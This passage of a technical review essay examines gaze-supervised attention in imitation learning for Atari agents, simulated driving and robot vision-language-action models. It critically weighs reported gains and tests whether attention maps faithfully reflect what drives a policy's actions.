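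For the proof to apply, the map would also have to match human gaze even after someone changed the misleading cue. Training encourages a match only on the recordings, where the cue and the action occur together. The proof is a reason to try the method, but it guarantees nothing about the trained agents.

### Results in 15 games

The Atari comparison covers ordinary games and versions with the previous action printed on the screen. It includes OREO, Park and colleagues' method, which does not use gaze. OREO groups similar-looking parts of the image, which roughly correspond to objects, and removes whole groups at random during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained eight networks for each game and method. The table gives the change in score relative to plain imitation in the same version of the game.

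| Method | Normal games: mean | Normal games: median | Printed action: mean | Printed action: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OREO (no gaze) | 13.0% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Coverage loss | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% | −1.3% |
| Predicting gaze as a second task | 5.2% | 1.8% | 12.8% | 8.6% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 15.8% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 8.8% | 27.1% | 21.5% |
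| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% | 21.2% | 32.7% | 27.0% |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 16.1% | 29.3% | 25.4% |

The researchers say in their abstract that GABRIL's gain is around 179% more than other methods' gains, but the table supports a smaller lead. GABRIL's mean gain is 35% larger than gaze-modulated dropout's in normal games and 51% larger in games with the printed action. In normal games, OREO does equally well without any eye tracking.

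The same scores also measure more directly how much the printed action misled each method, because a policy that ignored it should score about the same with or without it. Averaged over the 15 games, printing the action lowered the plain learner's score by 30%, OREO's by 31% and GABRIL's by 22%. OREO therefore seems to improve play in general without making the agent less vulnerable to this cue, whereas gaze gives some protection. But GABRIL's agents were still far from ignoring the printed action, and in Demon Attack their score fell from 1,123 to 437.

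The coverage loss gained 95% in the original study by Saran and colleagues but only 1.4% in the later comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues. The two groups used different recordings. Saran and colleagues also gave their plain learner a single frame, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned the number of frames for each method and were testing other people's methods against their own. The original results average 30 games played by each trained agent, so they don't measure how much performance varies from one training run to the next. The later comparison is stronger on that point, but neither study settles how well the coverage loss works.

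### Results in ten driving tasks

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also recorded 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. They chose the ten of 44 tasks that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion and collected 20 demonstrations of each. GABRIL improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting. These were the best results among the methods tested, which did not include OREO because it trained too slowly. They trained only one network per method, so luck in training may account for part of GABRIL's results.

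*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, suggests that a driving agent can get the same benefit without human gaze. The team used the same recordings without the eye tracking. They used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to pick out the objects that mattered for the driver's action, and trained the policy to keep its activity low elsewhere. Its driving score was 62.4% on familiar routes, compared with 47.8% for plain imitation, and 30.2% on new routes, compared with 12.2%. It also beat every gaze method, including GABRIL, by about 2 points. That lead is smaller than the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8 points, so the model's maps and the gaze maps seem to have worked about equally well.

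Gong and colleagues also marked the driver's actions on the frames with icons, including a red circle for the brake light. Their agent again had the highest scores, 44.7% on familiar routes and 26.8% on new ones. It scored higher without the icons, so they apparently still did some harm.

Gaze maps cannot help when the misleading cue is in the same place as the useful one. For instance, if a policy receives several frames, the paddle's movement between them reveals the player's last action, and the policy may learn to repeat that action. A mask that keeps the paddle bright preserves this cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that GABRIL was not designed for this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists the problem among several forms of causal confusion and notes that each has so far needed its own remedy, unless an expert is available to correct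 the agent during training.

### Two pictures of a left turn

Banayeeanzade and colleagues write that GABRIL makes agents "highly interpretable", because anyone can watch the activation map while the agent drives. The evidence is pictures of two moments at one intersection. In the first, the car is waiting at a traffic light to turn left. A few moments later, it has to let a bicycle pass. GABRIL's map covers the bicycle, the oncoming cars and the road the car is turning into, while the plain learner's map is harder to interpret.

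Two hand-picked frames cannot establish a general claim, but the choice of map is a bigger problem. GABRIL's loss trains this map to resemble human gaze, so the map would be expected to look sensible to people whether or not it is faithful. Saran and colleagues noted that their own activation maps likewise show only that the layer behaves as expected, so they also made blur-based saliency maps of a network trained with their loss to estimate rewards. In a Breakout frame, both the saliency and the player's gaze were on the ball. In a Ms. Pac-Man frame, the saliency missed one of the two places where the player was looking.

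Sensible-looking activation maps do not require gaze either. In Park and colleagues' map for Enduro, OREO's network responds to the approaching cars, while the plain learner's responds only to a small area around its own car and the scoreboard. Researchers could test whether GABRIL's driver yields because of the bicycle by removing the bicycle and seeing whether the car still waits, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues report no such test. Their scores with the printed action are better evidence of what their agents rely on, and show that the agents still use a cue that people would ignore.

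### Gaze in policies made of rules

Prabhakar and colleagues use gaze in a policy that people can read. A perception network estimates the probability of facts such as "the player is close to the enemy". The system multiplies each probability by a gaze score, which depends on how much of the predicted gaze falls on the objects involved. If 30% falls on the player and 60% on the enemy, the score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72, and a probability of 0.9 drops to about 0.65. Hand-written rules combine the facts into actions, and imitation learning sets the weight of each rule.

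Besides the large gain in Asterix, gaze raised the average score in Freeway from 24.6 to 30.0. The Seaquest average rose from 454 to 502, a difference that could be due to chance over 50 test games. Without gaze, the Asterix score fell as training data grew. Prabhakar and colleagues think the rule weights were fitting coincidences in the recordings, and that gaze prevented this by reducing the influence of objects the player ignored. That would make gaze a remedy for causal confusion, but they did not test this by adding a misleading cue.

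The rules let a reader trace an action back to named facts, which no heat map allows, but the gaze scores make those facts somewhat harder to read. A value of 0.05 can mean that the enemy is probably not close, or that it is certainly close but people would not be looking at it. A reader has to check the probability and the gaze score separately to know which. Prabhakar and colleagues call the policies interpretable because of their form, but do not test whether people can use the rules to predict what the agent will do.

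## Training robot policies with human gaze

The gaze methods for Atari games and simulated driving train each network for a single task, but a robot arm in a kitchen may have to find a different object with each instruction. Researchers increasingly control such arms with vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Two 2026 studies from the University of Hong Kong trained VLA models to attend where people look. Other groups use gaze to decide which part of the image a robot receives in detail, which supports a different kind of claim about what the robot used.

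### From an instruction to image patches

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) mainly uses a VLA model called Pi-0. Pi-0 divides each camera image into a grid of patches, such as 16 by 16, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The words of the instruction and the robot's joint positions also become tokens. A transformer, a network built from a stack of attention layers, passes information between the tokens. Pi-0 then outputs the next 50 movements in one batch.

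To find out which patches the instruction points to, Pani and Yang summarise all its words in a single query q. Each patch j has a key kⱼ, and its weight is

Sⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query. This is the same soft attention as in DeepMind's Atari agent, except that the query comes from the instruction and not from the agent's memory. The same picture can therefore produce one map for "pick up the bowl" and another for "open the drawer".

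The map comes from the last layer that handles images and text, where each patch's token already contains information from other patches and the instruction. The robot's movement tokens have their own queries and can attend to all the image, text and joint-position tokens.

### Turning gaze into a target

A gaze map has a value for every pixel, while the attention map has one for every patch. The researchers add up the gaze values inside each patch and divide by the total for the image, which gives a distribution G over the same patches as S. They then train the model to minimise

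L = L(action) + λ × Σ Gⱼ ln(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

The first term measures how far the predicted movements are from the demonstrator's. The second is the KL divergence from gaze to attention, weighted by λ. Saran and colleagues used the same divergence for Atari games, but applied it to a map of the network's activity instead of its attention weights. Neither method needs gaze data after training.

Suppose an image has only four patches, and the instruction's scores for them are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The attention weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If the gaze values in the patches add up to 30, 60, 10 and 0, the target is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0), and the divergence is about 0.40. Most of the penalty comes from the second patch, where the person looked most but the model put too little weight.

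### Gaze predicted by a network

Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so Pani and Yang predicted gaze with a network trained on first-person videos of people handling objects. The network processes short clips. As in GABRIL, the target for each frame also draws on several frames before and after it.

The main tests of the method used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In its LIBERO-Spatial part, the robot has to pick up a black bowl from one of ten places and put it on a plate. After 30,000 training steps, the model with the gaze penalty succeeded in 95.5% of attempts, compared with 85.9% for the ordinary model. More than half of this gain comes from a single position, with the bowl next to the plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. Success also rose in three other positions, stayed the same in four, and fell in two, including the cabinet drawer, where it dropped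 from 80% to 73.3%.

The average over all four parts of LIBERO rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. Another VLA model, OpenVLA, improved from 68.5% to 74.2%. Applying the penalty to the average of all layers, instead of only the last layer, gave 87.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, barely better than no penalty.

The researchers also report tests on a real robot, where success rates on three tasks rose from 32% to 44%, from 64% to 72% and from 30% to 40%. They write in the supplement that they have not yet evaluated the method on a physical robot, but that sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the supplement also has pictures of the real robot at work.

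Pani and Yang measure how closely the model's attention follows gaze by adding up the share of gaze that falls on the ten patches with the most attention. If three of those patches hold 30%, 10% and 5% of the gaze and the other seven hold none, the overlap is 45%. Ten patches chosen at random from 256 would hold about 4% of the gaze on average. The overlap was 19% for the ordinary model and 51% for the model with the penalty.

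The training directly rewards this overlap, so the increase shows only that the training worked. The measure also appears to use the gaze network's predictions, not recorded gaze. Those predictions seem reasonably accurate. The researchers recorded people watching the simulated tasks and compared the 64 regions where people looked most with the 64 that the network ranked highest. On average, the regions shared by both sets made up 82.3% of all the regions in either set.

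Pani and Yang go further in their abstract, claiming that training produces "interpretable visualizations that mirror human strategies, enhancing trust in robotic systems". Their evidence is the overlap and a selection of pictures in which the trained model's attention is concentrated on the relevant object. They did not ask people whether the maps made them trust the robot more, or test whether the maps help anyone predict when it will fail. The maps might help with prediction, since in one picture of a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the model's attention was on a cabinet handle. But one example cannot show how often the attention is on the right object when the robot fails. In those cases, a sensible-looking map would give people misplaced confidence.

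### Recording the operator's gaze

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the predictions with recorded gaze. Twenty people remotely controlled a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze 300 times a second. Each person demonstrated each of 40 tasks 15 times, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each. Because the operators watched the same camera images that the policy will receive, every gaze point already has a position in one of those images.

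The operators could switch between a fixed camera above the table and one on each wrist, seeing one picture at a time, but the policy receives all three. The researchers therefore had to work out where a gaze point in one picture belongs in the other two. They use the measured depth to find the point in space the operator was looking at, then use the known camera positions to calculate where that point should appear in the other two pictures. A program that matches visual features between images then corrects the calculated position. On 300 frames marked by hand, the calculated position was off by 2.57 patches on average, and the correction reduced this to 1.36 patches.

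The transfer fails if, for example, the object is hidden from the second camera. It succeeded for 71.0% of targets for the right wrist camera and 79.4% for the left. When it fails, the researchers put the target at the centre of the picture, so about a quarter of the wrist cameras' training targets in the tasks they checked contain no information about where the person looked.

They then trained policies for 18 of the tasks, starting from π0.5, the successor to Pi-0. For each task, they tested one policy trained with the gaze penalty and one trained without it, running each 100 times on the real robot. In half the trials, they changed the scene by moving objects, altering the appearance of nearby ones or adding new ones. The table gives the average success rates.

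| Trials | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Changed scenes | 40.3% | 50.3% |
| All trials | 48.1% | 58.6% |

Success was higher with gaze on all 18 tasks. The gain ranged from 3 percentage points for hitting a nail with a hammer to 25 for putting a cup on a plate. The 95% intervals for the overall success rates are 45.8% to 50.4% without gaze and 56.3% to 60.8% with it, so chance in the trials cannot explain the difference. These intervals do not account for chance in training.

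The gain from the gaze penalty was 10.0 points in changed scenes and 11.0 in familiar ones. If gaze worked mainly by keeping the policy from relying on misleading cues, the gain should have been larger in changed scenes, where those cues stop working. The penalty seems to have made the policies better in general without making them much less sensitive to changes. Similarly, in Pani and Yang's simulations, blanking one camera lowered success by 31 points with the gaze penalty and by 30 without it.

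### Does it have to be human gaze?

Any penalty on attention might help by concentrating it, even if the target doesn't come from people. To check this, Pani and colleagues trained policies for six of the tasks with other targets. One was gaze predicted by a network, apparently of the same design that Pani and Yang had used. Another always put the weight near the centre of the picture, and a third spread it evenly over all patches.

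| Attention target | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| Centre of the picture | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

Recorded gaze did best on each of the six tasks. Predicted gaze achieved a little over half the gain of recorded gaze without any eye tracking. The central target made the policies slightly worse than no target, even though it was concentrated, so concentration alone does not help. This suggests that the central targets the researchers use when a transfer fails may be reducing GazeAct's performance.

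Training the attention weights towards the even target lowered success by 10 points here and by 29 points in Pani and Yang's simulations, from 85.9% to 57.1%. Training towards a useless target should do little harm if the weights have no connection with the robot's movements. The penalty therefore affects behaviour as well as the map, but the experiment cannot show how, because the penalty also changes earlier layers that the movements depend on.

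The controls don't include a target that marks the objects named in the instruction, which is the most obvious alternative to gaze. When Gong and colleagues had a vision-language model pick out the important objects in driving scenes, their policy did about as well as one trained on gaze. Another useful control would pair each frame with gaze recorded at a different moment of the same task. If success stayed at 73.5%, the policy would be benefiting from where people usually look rather than from where they looked in each frame.

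The results also depend heavily on λ. With recorded gaze, average success on the six tasks fell from 73.5% when λ was 0.001 to 58.0% at 0.01 and 38.0% at 10. Pani and Yang found the same order in simulation, where success was 90.8%, 82.2% and 41.6%.

The relative size of the two losses may explain why such a small λ works best. The divergence of 0.40 in the four-patch example adds 0.0004 to the loss when λ is 0.001, 0.004 when it is 0.01, and 4 when it is 10. In *ActGaze*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hide parts of the picture and derive attention targets from the policy's resulting errors. They consider π0.5 ready for this step once its action loss is below 0.002. If the action loss in GazeAct is similar, the gaze penalty is a small correction at the lowest λ but thousands of times larger than the action loss at the highest. Neither gaze study tried a λ below 0.001, so the best value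 may be lower still.

Both groups conclude that gaze should guide attention loosely. This makes sense for the robot's performance, but it weakens the attention map as an explanation, because the best-performing setting also leaves the model most free to use what people did not look at.

### Two baselines for the same test

Pani and colleagues also tested their method on LIBERO-Spatial, with gaze from people who watched recorded demonstrations. Success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. Pani and Yang reached 95.5% with predicted gaze, but the two final scores are not comparable. The models without gaze differ by 28 points (57.9% and 85.9%), so the two studies must have set up the test differently. Only the gains within each study, 11.7 and 9.6 points, are evidence about gaze, and they are too similar to favour either recorded or predicted gaze.

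The number of cameras may explain the difference. In GazeAct, people watched the simulated demonstrations from a single view. For each of the ten bowl positions, the success rate of its model without gaze is 1.3 to 2.0 points higher than the rate Pani and Yang report for their model without gaze when one camera was blank. Such a close match is surprising for separately trained models of different types, but it would fit if GazeAct's robot had fewer views.

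### Cameras that see detail only where they look

Gaze can also determine what visual input the robot receives. Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Look, Focus, Act*, built a system that imitates the fovea. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls two robot arms by hand and a third, which carries a stereo camera, by moving their head. The headset also records the operator's gaze. The policy learns to imitate the gaze as well as the movements, because no operator supplies the gaze when the robot works alone.

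The system arranges image patches around the predicted gaze point, with small patches at the centre and larger ones in the rings around it. It then shrinks the larger patches to the size of the central ones, so the robot receives fine detail near the gaze point and a coarse picture elsewhere. This takes 20 patches, while a uniform grid with the same fine detail takes 324. Using fewer patches cuts computation in the part of the network that processes images by 94%.

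The researchers compared two versions of this design with two uniform grids. In one version, a separate network predicts the gaze from a reduced copy of the whole picture. In the other, the policy predicts its next gaze point together with its next movements. The table shows average results over six simulated tasks, using image networks with the same pretraining.

| What the policy receives | Patches | Usual scene | Distracting objects added |
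|---|---|---|---|
| Fine grid | 324 | 69.5% | 45.3% |
| Coarse grid | 20 | 66.3% | 36.0% |
| Detail at gaze, separate gaze network | 20 | 73.8% | 50.5% |
| Detail at gaze, gaze predicted with movements | 20 | 62.7% | 50.2% |

Each result in this table is the best of ten tests at different stages of training, so all are somewhat too high. Chuang and colleagues conclude that seeing detail only at the gaze point makes a robot more robust to distracting objects. The final scores support this, but the version with the separate gaze network lost 23 points when they added the objects, almost as much as the fine grid (24). The version that predicts gaze along with its movements lost only about 13. In two tasks on a real robot, with 50 trials for each condition, the differences between the fine grid and the gaze system could be due to chance.

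The failures show how much the robot depends on its gaze. In a test-tube pouring task, distracting objects could draw the predicted gaze away from the right place, and success with the separate gaze network fell from 92% to 30%. In another task, the robot has to shift its gaze from a package to a small hook at the edge of the picture. The version that predicts gaze together with movements succeeded only 30% of the time, because its picture showed the hook too coarsely for the robot to find it.

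When Pani and Yang tried this approach in their own simulations, the success rate was 78.5%, compared with 85.9% for the ordinary model. Their version only removed detail from the edges of the picture, without adding any at the centre. *FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) adds detail in the area where the robot will act next. The robot predicts a box around that area and receives an enlarged crop of it, taken from the camera's original picture, alongside the full view at low resolution. The training boxes come from annotations of the gripper and the objects, not from human gaze.

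The experiment separates the effect of learning where to look from the effect of seeing more there. With two ordinary cameras, the robot succeeded in 25.0% of 48 real trials. Training the model to predict the boxes, without giving it the crops, raised this to 31.3%, an increase within the margin of error. Giving it the crops as well raised success to 66.7%. In this system, nearly all the benefit came from giving the model the crops. This does not contradict the GazeAct results, because training with a prediction task differs from penalizing attention.

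### Learning where to look without human gaze

In *EyeRobot 2.0*, Hari, Kerr and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a two-armed robot to direct its gaze, without recording anyone's eyes. The stereo camera does not move. Instead, the system warps its two wide-angle images to show what a pair of eyes would see if they turned towards the same point. It then takes several crops around the centre, from a narrow, detailed one to a wide, coarse one. Because the warping also works on recordings, the researchers can try different gaze directions on demonstrations they have already collected.

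In the first of two training stages, a gaze policy learns to find any object it is given from a short list for the task. It earns more reward the closer its gaze point is to the object's position in space. In the second stage, a small network called the target selector learns which object on the list to look at and when. At the same time, a gripper policy learns to imitate the demonstrator's movements from the resulting pictures. The selector earns more reward when the gripper policy's predictions are more accurate, so the robot learns to look at whatever helps it predict the demonstrator's movements.

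On seven real tasks, such as putting a straw through the lid of a cup, EyeRobot succeeded in 66.5% of trials on average. A policy with the same stereo images but no gaze succeeded in 27%, and a policy with one head-level image and images from two wrist cameras succeeded in 52%. Replacing the crops with one wide view for each eye lowered EyeRobot's success rate to 46.5%.

Hari and colleagues also scattered colourful objects on the table in three of the tasks. With the gaze policy, the robot's first grasp succeeded in 56 of 75 trials, compared with 35 for the policy with wrist cameras and 12 for the policy without gaze. But it completed the whole task in only 17 of the 75, compared with at least three-quarters of trials on the same tasks without the extra objects. Most of its misses happened when it was looking at the wrong place.

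### What a limited input can rule out

A policy trained with a gaze penalty still has access to every part of the picture. Suppose a GazeAct policy's attention map is bright on a cup and dark on a red marker beside it. The movement tokens can still draw on the marker's patch through their own queries, and the cup's patch may contain information about the marker from earlier layers. The map therefore doesn't show that the robot would act the same way if someone removed the marker.

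Limiting the policy's input can give that assurance, for the same reason that hard selection does in Tang and colleagues' game-playing agent. If two camera images differ only in details that the limit removes, the policy must choose the same action for both, provided that everything else it receives is the same, including the gaze point and any random numbers it uses.

Limiting what a policy sees away from the gaze point rules out only the influence of the information removed. The systems of Chuang and colleagues and of Hari and colleagues keep the outer parts of the picture at coarse resolution. Suppose a system replaces each block of 4 by 4 pixels in an outer patch with its average. A block that is black on the left and white on the right becomes the same grey as one that is black on top and white below, so the policy cannot tell which way the edge runs. A large red object would still be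 visible as a patch of red. We can therefore conclude that fine detail far from the gaze point did not guide the movement, but not that the robot ignored everything there.

A camera that physically turns sets a stricter limit, because it records nothing outside its field of view. *TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026) compared simulated robots that turn a head camera with ones that have a fixed camera, using the same demonstrations for both. The moving camera, which covers about 70 degrees, raised average success on tasks that require searching by 8 to 26 points, depending on the robot and the type of policy. However, these robots also had wrist cameras, so an object outside the head camera's view could still affect their movements.

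The gaze point can also carry information from the parts of the picture that the limit removes. When a separate network predicts gaze from the whole picture, an object at the edge can move the gaze and so change the action, just as discarded patches could change the selection in the game-playing agent. EyeRobot 2.0 partly prevents this. Its target selector receives only the positions of the robot's arms, so a distracting object cannot directly change which object the selector chooses, though it can still make the gaze policy look in the wrong place for the chosen object.

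Using gaze as an input has the advantage that researchers can change it and watch what the robot does. *Gaze2Act* (2026) describes a robot that receives a person's gaze while it works. In one example, the intended target changed while the robot was reaching for a cup, and the robot switched to handing over the other one. A policy trained with a gaze penalty has no gaze input to change after training.

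A limited input still shows only what the robot could have used. In one task, EyeRobot 2.0 had to cap a marker pen and zip it into a pencil pouch, and it looked at the pouch for parts of the task. Hari and colleagues think the robot was using it as a sort of anchor, and note that the pouch was always in roughly the same place in the demonstrations. The robot expresses its movements relative to the point it is looking at, so a steady reference point can help even if nothing about the object there matters to the current movement. Someone watching the robot's gaze would know which part of the table it saw in most detail, but could easily be wrong about why it was looking there.

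## Whether supervised attention shows what drives the action

When training pushes a policy's map towards human gaze, as in GABRIL, GazeAct and Pani and Yang's robot policies, the resulting match is not evidence that the map is faithful, because the policy could still compute its action from something else.

### A perfect match with no influence

It is easy to construct a network whose attention map matches gaze exactly and has no bearing on its action. Take a driving network with two features: p is 1 if a pedestrian is ahead, and l is 1 if the brake light on the dashboard is on. Drivers look mostly at the pedestrian, so training on gaze gives the pedestrian a weight of 0.9 and the light a weight of 0.1. The attention layer passes on a = 0.9p + 0.1l. Another path carries l around the layer, and the braking force is

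b = ca + dl

where c and d are learned numbers. In the recordings, the light is on exactly when there is a pedestrian, and the driver then brakes with a force of 1. The network imitates the driver perfectly as long as c + d = 1. If c is 1 and d is 0, it brakes with a force of 0.9 for a pedestrian even when the light is off. If c is 0 and d is 1, it ignores pedestrians and copies the light. The attention map is the same in both cases, and so are the imitation loss and the gaze loss, which are zero.

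Large robot policies have many such paths. GazeAct's penalty affected behaviour, but that does not show that the policy uses the regions its attention map highlights.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues make a similar argument in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) about driving policies that write out their reasoning before they act. If the written steps determine the action, they must be consistent with the scene, with one another and with the action. But consistency doesn't show that the steps determine the action, because a policy can write consistent reasoning and compute its action without using it. Agreement with human gaze is even weaker evidence that an attention map is faithful, because a faithful map need not agree with gaze at all. For example, if a policy uses the edge of a table to judge distance and people ignore that edge, a faithful map must still mark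 it.

### Removing and restoring regions

Deletion and insertion tests check a map against the network's output instead of against people. In a deletion test, researchers remove the regions of an image from brightest to dimmest on the map and record the output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should change early. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the regions in the same order. If the map is faithful, the original output should return early.

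Suppose four regions contribute 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to a classifier's confidence. Removing them in that order lowers its confidence from 1 to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. If we plot confidence against the fraction of regions removed, the area under the curve is 0.25. A map that ranked the regions in reverse would give an area of 0.75. In an insertion test, the first ranking would give 0.75 and the reverse 0.25, and a larger area is better. For a robot, researchers can measure how far its predicted movement shifts, or how often it still completes the task. In the braking example, a deletion test would identify the network that copies the light, because removing the pedestrian would leave the braking force at 1.

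As with blurring, the main objection is that training includes no such images, so the network's output may change only because the image is unfamiliar. Researchers can partly control for this by removing equally large areas elsewhere. *See like a Robot* (2026) describes a robot policy that receives the three-dimensional position of every visible point. Masking the positions of the robot and the target object lowered the policy's success on eight tasks. With the same mask over an irrelevant place, or with the same number of scattered pixels masked, the policy still succeeded in about 52% of trials, so masking in general did not cause the drop.

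Removing an object from the image can also miss a real dependence, because a cup-shaped grey patch still shows where the cup is. Atrey and colleagues avoided both problems by editing the game's state, but a camera image has no such state to edit. Foutter and colleagues altered driving scenes with AI image editing, which can keep the picture realistic but may change more than the researchers intended.

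### Training maps on object outlines

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, note that earlier work on supervised attention did not measure faithfulness in this way, and they ran both tests on their own method. It uses segmentation masks, which outline the object in each training image. What they call attention is a saliency map in this field's usual terms. It comes from Grad-CAM, a method that weights the features in a late layer by how strongly the output depends on them. Training adds the term

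λ(β − α)

to the usual loss, where α is the map's average value inside the outline and β is its average value outside. Some earlier methods penalised only β, which a completely dark map would satisfy.

Supervising Grad-CAM constrains the network more directly than supervising attention weights, because Grad-CAM is calculated from the output. In the braking example, if the network copied the light, its Grad-CAM map would be dark on the pedestrian, and training would penalise it. The network could still copy the light without penalty through a path that bypassed the layer where Grad-CAM is applied.

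The researchers trained six kinds of image classifier on breast scans, pets and flowers. They compared CAMAL with ordinary training and supervision based on CLIP, a general-purpose image and text model that roughly guesses where the object is. With one standard network on the pet photographs, the map's overlap with the animal was 67% for CAMAL, 11% for ordinary training and 2.5% for CLIP-based supervision.

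The improvement in faithfulness was much smaller. Over all networks and datasets, CAMAL's area under the deletion curve was 13.6% lower than with ordinary training, and its area under the insertion curve was 6.4% higher. Compared with CLIP-based supervision, which is the comparison the abstract cites, they were 39% lower and 35.3% higher. These figures imply that CLIP-based supervision made maps less faithful than ordinary training did. Yet networks trained with CLIP-based supervision classified images about as accurately as CAMAL's.

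These tests compare different networks as well as different maps. The researchers removed pixels by turning them black, and if a network handles black areas badly, its confidence will drop quickly whatever the map shows. Plotting a curve of each network's confidence as pixels are removed in random order would separate the effect of the network from that of the map.

Hundal and colleagues also trained reinforcement learning agents in four environments based on the shooting game Doom. No frame has a known correct action, so they calculated the map from the agent's estimate of future reward, and it therefore concerns that estimate, not the choice of action. CAMAL brought the maps significantly closer to the outlines, but the gain in score was not significant. The researchers ran no deletion or insertion test on the agents, arguing that removing parts of single frames is less meaningful because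 the output may depend on future states. That is not a strong reason, since Greydanus and colleagues measured the immediate effect of blurring on an agent's action scores. The abstract mentions better faithfulness in both kinds of learning, but the experiments support this only for image classifiers.

### Blocking attention in robot policies

Several groups have altered attention directly. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention connections inside π0.5 and counted how often the simulated robot still succeeded. They either stopped the movement tokens from attending to the image or the text, or stopped the image and text tokens from attending to each other beforehand. Each figure is for 200 attempts in one part of the LIBERO benchmark.

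| Blocked in π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Movements to image | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Movements to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Image and text to each other | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Image and text to each other, and movements to text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

The robot needs its attention to the image, so these weights do matter. But the Goal results show that reading a patch's weight as interest in that part of the picture can be misleading. The robot did as well as before when its movement tokens could not attend to the instruction, but almost always failed when image and text could not exchange information. The instruction evidently reaches the movements through the image patches, so a patch with a high weight may matter partly for the information it contains about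 the instruction.

The LIBERO-10 results support the objection about unfamiliar inputs, though here those inputs arise inside the network. Separating image and text reduced success to zero, but also hiding the text from the movement tokens raised it to 71.5%. Missing information cannot explain the drop to zero, because the second change removed even more information. More likely, text tokens that had never mixed with the image were so unlike those in training that they disrupted the movements. Shi and colleagues caution that their interventions show which connections are necessary under one kind of damage, and that such failures are not equivalent to those a robot would meet in normal use.

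In OpenVLA, the patch with the most attention was on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, compared with 63% in π0.5. Yet OpenVLA coped better than π0.5 when its movement tokens could not attend to the image, still succeeding in 44% of attempts on Spatial, so more concentrated attention did not mean greater dependence on it. But replacing the target objects with background lowered π0.5's success by 76 points on average, so the objects it attended to did matter.

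*EWAM* (2026) gives a more favourable example. Its attention profiles suggested that a robot model draws on the scene and instruction in early layers and on predicted video in middle layers. Versions trained without one of these connections succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 83% for the full design. Letting the late layers attend only to the planned actions did not lower the success rate. These results fit the profiles, although the five-point gap is modest and each version could adapt during training.

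Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, intervened on the reasoning that a vision-language model writes before answering a question about a picture. They gave the model the correct answer and noted which fifth of the image patches it attended to most. They then ranked the tokens of the model's own written reasoning by how much of their visual attention fell on those patches. Hiding the top 15% of these tokens from later ones lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than hiding low-ranked tokens, random tokens or tokens at similar positions. The differences were large, between 0.85 and 1.01 standard deviations, over 1,429 responses to 200 questions.

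Attention therefore carried information about which words mattered. But the researchers removed only words, not parts of the picture. A phrase such as "the sign says 40" probably coincides with attention to the sign, and removing the phrase could hurt performance because of what the phrase says. Zheng and colleagues treat attention as a useful proxy, not a causal explanation.

An attention map can also stay the same when a policy's dependence on an object changes. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modified the late layers of π0.5 without retraining it. Each layer normally adds its own update to the movement tokens' features, and they replaced these updates with a running average over successive layers. Covering the target object with the picture's average colour then changed the features in layer 18 by 8.7%, compared with 5.6% in the original policy. The predicted movements also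 became more sensitive to the object's pixels, but the attention maps looked much the same and the object's share of attention hardly changed.

Much of the increase was not specific to the object, since the reported ratios imply that covering a similar area elsewhere changed the features by about 4.4%, up from 3.1%. Still, comparing the two versions' attention maps would not have revealed the difference.

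Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, compared attention with a score based on interventions. They hid random parts of the image 100 times, recorded how far π0.5's predicted action moved each time, and scored each region by the average change when it was hidden. To make the altered inputs less unusual, they propose replacing a patch's features with their average over the training data, though their published procedure blurs the image instead. They then altered irrelevant parts of the scene in three ways and checked whether the maps changed most when the actions did. For the three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for their score and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. Attention tracked changes in action less closely than their score did, but the test favours their score because it is itself calculated from changes in action.

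They also found that policies failed more often on tasks where the score marked irrelevant regions (a correlation of −0.77 with success). But the 41 tasks included both familiar and new ones, and a task's being new could cause both the failures and the scattered maps. The correlation therefore does not show that reliance on the background caused the failures.

### Learning targets from the policy's own errors

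In ActGaze, Zhu and colleagues first train π0.5 on a task, then freeze it. They mask whole camera views and blur small blocks of patches, and measure the relevance of each region S as

r(S) = L(image with S altered) − L(original image)

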